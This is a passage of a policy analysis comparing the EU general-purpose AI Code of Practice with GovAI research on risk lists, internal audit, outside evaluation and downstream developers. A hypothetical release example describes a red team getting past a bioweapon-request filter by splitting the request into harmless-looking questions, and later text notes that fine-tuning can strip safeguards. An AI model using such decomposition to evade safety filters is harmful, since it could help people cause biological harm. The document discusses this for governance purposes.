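The results also warrant some caution. Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. Only 7.9 percent of respondents worked in industry. Respondents could also agree that a measure would be effective without supporting it. Sharing safety cases scored relatively low, and 7 percent thought it was not yet feasible. But in the paper's list, this measure has the same description as a separate measure on disclosing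 how a company makes decisions, so it is unclear what respondents had in mind.

### Which risks count

The survey and the Code each focus on four risks, but their lists differ. Uuk and colleagues took theirs from a recital of the AI Act: disruption of critical sectors; harm to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; and harmful bias and discrimination. The Code leaves out discrimination and lists CBRN risks, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Companies must assess these four for every model and set risk tiers for each.

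In a March 2025 letter to the Commission, a group of MEPs objected that the third draft let companies choose whether to assess certain other risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The final text partly meets their objection. Companies must now consider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, including discrimination and risks to privacy and democratic processes. But each company judges whether any of these is a systemic risk of its model, so it can conclude that discrimination is not. It must treat the four risks on the Code's list as systemic.

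The disagreement is about the Act's definition of systemic risk, which mentions fundamental rights but also requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. In their statement on the final text, the drafters called this link to the most advanced capabilities the core of the definition. They asked the Commission to clarify that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier. They were arguing about which companies the rules should apply to, but the same reading also favours a short list of risks. Much less advanced models can discriminate too, so discrimination is harder to fit into this reading than help with building a biological weapon. The MEPs could answer that the Act's own recital lists discrimination.

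GovAI does not appear to have taken a position on this. Its papers on thresholds and safety cases focus on large-scale dangers, but that focus alone does not show that the researchers wanted to leave other risks out. Buhl and colleagues focused on catastrophic risks mainly because companies' frameworks did, and said that safety cases could also address other risks. Koessler and colleagues wrote that discrimination and disinformation are harder to measure than deaths, but that regulators and companies should not neglect them for that reason.

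## Do the Code's rules on company governance and outside checks match GovAI research?

Anderljung's working group covered Commitment 8 of the Code, which sets out who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The commitment divides this responsibility much as GovAI's Jonas Schuett (now Freund) had proposed for AI companies in 2022. But Schuett had adapted a model that banks and many other companies already used, so the drafters could have found it without GovAI. The Code's rules on outside checks match GovAI research less closely. GovAI researchers had worked out how an outsider could review whether a company follows its own safety framework, but the Code does not require such a review.

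### The three lines of defence

Many companies organise risk management by a model known as the three lines of defence. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, worked out what it would look like at a company such as OpenAI or Google. The board of directors oversees the whole arrangement, and below it are the three lines:

- The first line takes risks and manages them. At an AI company, it consists of the people who do research and develop products, up to an executive such as the chief technology officer.
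- The second line monitors how the first line manages risk and lends it expertise. It includes the risk management and legal teams, with a chief risk officer in charge of the risk management process.
- The third line audits the other two. It is a team of internal auditors, independent of management, who report directly to the board.

The board needs the auditors because most of its members work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. In 2022, big technology companies had internal auditors, but these often neglected AI's risks to society. Smaller research companies usually had none.

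Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that internal auditors could find safety practices that look good on paper but do not work, and could be a contact point for whistleblowers. But auditors would also slow the company down, could be captured by senior managers, and would help only if they could recognise bad practices.

There is little evidence that the three lines reduce risk. Schuett found no high-quality studies of the whole model and only a few of internal audit. One of these, a survey of 37 chief auditors at multinational companies in Germany, measured only perceived risk. It found that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of other units. Critics say that nobody is really in charge when several people share the role, and that the second line may see only what the first line chooses to show it. Schuett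 thought the model could still help if companies implemented it well, but described the case for it as largely theoretical.

### The four responsibilities in Measure 8.1

Measure 8.1 of the final text, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires companies to define four responsibilities. It also describes an arrangement that the AI Office will presume sufficient if it suits the risks of the company's models. The table compares that arrangement with Schuett's.

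| Responsibility in the Code | Who would hold it under the Code | Nearest equivalent in Schuett's model |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another independent body | The board and its committees |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or products, and the managers below them | First line |
| Support and monitoring | An executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer | Second line |
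| Assurance | For example, a head of internal audit, with an audit team or equivalent and outside help "as appropriate" | Third line |

The main difference concerns the auditors. Schuett partly defines internal auditors by their independence from management. The Code explicitly bars the executive who monitors risk from also running research or product development, but it has no equally explicit rule for whoever provides assurance, which could be "a relevant sub-committee". A company may use an equivalent instead of setting up an audit team. Smaller companies can do without one if the board periodically assesses how the company manages systemic risk.

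To see how the four responsibilities fit together, suppose a company wants to release a model. Its safety framework requires any model that can troubleshoot laboratory work on dangerous viruses to have a filter that blocks such requests. The head of research owns the risk. Research managers test the model, find that it has this capability, and add the filter. The chief risk officer then asks a separate team to attack the filter. The team gets past it by splitting a dangerous request into several harmless-looking questions, so the head of research has to improve the filter before the company can treat the risk as acceptable.

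The internal auditors check whether the company did what it promised in its framework, without needing to test the model again. They check whether the tests took place before the decision to release, whether the risk team saw all the results or only a selection, and whether anyone loosened the standards as the release date approached. The head of internal audit reports the findings to the board's risk committee, which can question the executives. As a last resort, the board can replace the executives.

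The Code calls for assurance about the company's processes but does not require it before each launch, so auditors might not examine every release. The Code also does not specify who makes the final decision. The company only has to tell the AI Office how it decided.

The rest of Commitment 8 is about whether these people can do their jobs. Measure 8.2 covers their resources, including the computing power a risk team needs to run its own tests. Measure 8.3 requires companies to promote a healthy risk culture and lists possible signs of one, such as anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. Whistleblower protection was a separate commitment in the third draft but is now only one item on that list.

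### Did the model come from GovAI?

Schuett's papers came out early enough to have influenced the Code, in December 2022 and May 2023, while the first draft of the Code came out in November 2024. Anderljung very probably knew the earlier paper, since Schuett thanked Anderljung in the acknowledgements. Under the first draft, companies were to ensure ownership of systemic risk at executive and board level. By the third draft, the commitment had its present three parts: clear responsibilities, appropriate resources and a healthy risk culture. The wording came closer to describing a full system of risk governance while Anderljung was vice-chair, although Schaake and Reuel worked on it too.

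But the drafters could have found the model in many other places. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, which Schuett cites, 75 percent of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. In a 2021 survey of 415 chief auditors in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, the figure was 88 percent overall and 96 percent for financial institutions. Banking regulators had recommended the model since the financial crisis. The Code also uses EU banking law's term for the board, "management body in its supervisory function", while Schuett used "governing body".

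By the test set out earlier, the general division of responsibilities is therefore only weak evidence of GovAI's influence, but the details are better evidence. Schuett had noted that nobody seemed to have made a concrete proposal for applying the model to AI companies. Like Schuett's paper, the Code makes the heads of research and product development responsible for the risks they create, and has them delegate to managers of particular research areas or products. Both texts use the term "cascading responsibility structure" for this. It is plausible that this part of the Code drew on the paper, directly or through someone who had read it. According to GovAI's staff profile of Jonas Freund, Freund regularly advises AI companies and governments, so the idea could have reached the drafters by several routes.

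On 28 October 2026, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, an official interpretation of Commitment 8. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it considers most in need of clarification. It examines the wording, the related law and the purpose of the rules, and includes a detailed checklist for companies. The catalogue entry lists the author as the Commission's Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, which includes the AI Office, and names no individuals, so there is no public sign of whether anyone from GovAI worked on it. The publication also states that all three measures reflect best practices from other safety-critical industries, which supports the view that the drafters had sources besides GovAI.

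Schuett's influence on how others interpret the Code is easier to show. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) wrote *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* to inform guidance on Commitment 8. They built on Schuett's work and thanked Aidan Homewood, another GovAI researcher, for advice. They note that the Code lets companies decide how to organise assurance and whether to use their own staff. Auditing a model directly gives the best evidence of dangerous capabilities, but that evidence goes out of date quickly and collecting it can delay a release. Audits of governance, such as who may override a safety decision, are cheaper and stay valid for longer. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in having a chief auditor inside the company who brings in outside specialists, partly because the company can then control who sees its most sensitive information.

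### Outside evaluation of models

Outsiders can test a model's capabilities or review whether its developer follows its safety framework. The Code has detailed rules on outside testing. Besides running its own tests, a company must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. They must receive adequate access, information and time, and the Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Where appropriate, they also get a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, because safeguards can hide its capabilities.

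A company can skip outside testing in two cases. The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code came out. The new model must not score materially higher on relevant benchmarks, and the company must have no reason to expect a material increase in risk. The second is when the company looked for evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but failed to appoint any who were qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

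In both cases, the company makes the initial judgement and justifies it to the AI Office. Muller and Teilhard De Chardin, in *GPAI Code of Practice*, welcomed the requirement for independent assessment but saw potential loopholes. The exception for a failed search is more worrying because few organisations can test for risks such as help with biological weapons, so a company could honestly fail to find an evaluator for the risks where outside testing matters most.

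After release, companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, again unless the model is similarly safe or safer. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication of the findings by at most 30 business days. These requirements help outside researchers, who otherwise depend on a company's goodwill.

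The third draft went further in one respect, with a separate commitment for companies to obtain independent assessments of systemic risk before release, including model evaluations. The final text moves the duty to an appendix and limits it to model evaluations. Outside evaluators now test the model and the company decides what the results mean for the overall risk, whereas an assessor under the draft could have questioned how the company estimated the risk of an attack.

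### Outside review of companies

A model can pass every outside test even if its developer has broken promises in its safety framework, for example by leaving the model poorly protected against theft. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that an independent reviewer assess whether a company is complying with its framework. Reviews could improve compliance and reassure the board and the public, but they cost money, can expose sensitive information and may damage the company's reputation.

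Homewood and colleagues described a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option for each practical choice, such as who conducts the review, what reviewers may see and how much the company publishes. A company could therefore start with the minimalist options.

The Code covers some of the same questions but lets the company answer them. When a company carries out its regular review of its framework, it must record each time it failed to follow the framework and why. If there is a risk of further failures, it must plan how to prevent them. The rule on sending the framework to the AI Office does not mention this review. The company must have an outside review of its security only in some cases, notably if it lacks the expertise to validate its own measures.

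The paper is from May 2025, after the third draft and the last deadline for written comments, so it could have influenced only the final weeks of drafting, and there is no sign that it did. The GovAI researchers behind the earlier grading rubric had also valued outside scrutiny of frameworks, so the Code departs here from what several of Anderljung's colleagues favoured. It is not public whether Anderljung argued for such reviews and lost, or thought them premature.

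### What the public can see

The third draft had a commitment on public transparency, which the final text reduces to a single measure under record-keeping. Companies must still publish summaries where necessary, but they can remove sensitive commercial information and need not summarise the Model Report for a model that is similarly safe or safer. MEPs criticised these late cuts to transparency. The cuts also make GovAI's rubric harder for outsiders to use, since they can't grade a framework they haven't read.

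Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that even the AI Office sees too little of how companies make safety decisions. Companies decide what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, and do not have to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy to make these choices visible. The complaint is somewhat overstated for companies that signed the Code, because they must give the AI Office a detailed justification for each release and explain how they decided to go ahead. The complaint applies better to what the public can see. Hungary has proposed a more intrusive solution, placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

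GovAI researchers have since found the Code too loose in at least one area. In October 2026, GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* concluded that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks and report them to the AI Office. Providers use different methods, baselines and formats, which makes their results hard to compare. It is also hard to see how they respond when a test produces worrying results. The report's recommendations include a standard format for stating how much a model would help someone cause biological harm, and a named response for each capability threshold. These fit GovAI's earlier advice to start with broad principles and add rules as good practice becomes clearer.

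### Developers who modify other companies' models

These duties apply only to providers of models with systemic risk. GovAI researchers published two papers in spring 2025 on which providers that should include, but neither could have changed the Code's scope, because the Act and the Commission's guidelines determine who is included.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) is about downstream developers, who modify another company's model. They can make the model more capable or remove its safeguards, which undermines rules that bind only the original company. But there are a great many of them, and regulating them all directly would be difficult and could stifle innovation. Williams and colleagues expected that the law would need to require the original companies to guard against dangerous modifications. They thought direct rules might also be justified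 for downstream developers who could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines cover very few downstream developers. As a rule of thumb, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 2 × 10^25. Removing a model's safeguards can take a tiny fraction of that, so a developer could make a model much more dangerous without taking on any of a provider's duties.

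The Code addresses part of this problem by placing requirements on the original company, as Williams and colleagues preferred. The company must make its safeguards robust enough to withstand attempts to remove them by further training, taking into account how it releases the model. This is weak evidence of GovAI's influence because the paper came out in the same month as the third draft, and by then AI researchers widely knew that further training could remove safeguards.

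### How many models will the rules cover?

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), co-written by Sam Manning of GovAI, forecast how many models would exceed various compute thresholds. It came out in April 2025, between the Code's third draft and final text. It estimated with 90 percent confidence that 103 to 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. A threshold ten times higher would still cover 45 to 148. It also forecast that the number of new models above a fixed threshold would grow every year.

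A threshold could instead move with the largest training run so far, covering only models trained with at least a tenth of that run's computing power. The median forecast was that such a threshold would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028.

The forecast fits the drafters' warning, in a July 2025 statement accompanying the Code, that the EU's threshold might soon cover hundreds of models. They may have had this paper in mind. Their assumption that the rules would apply to 5 to 15 companies is not directly comparable, because one company can release many models. The forecast becomes a problem for the Code's design if many of the additional models come from new and smaller companies, which would need their own risk committees, auditors and outside evaluators. The July guidelines left the threshold unchanged.
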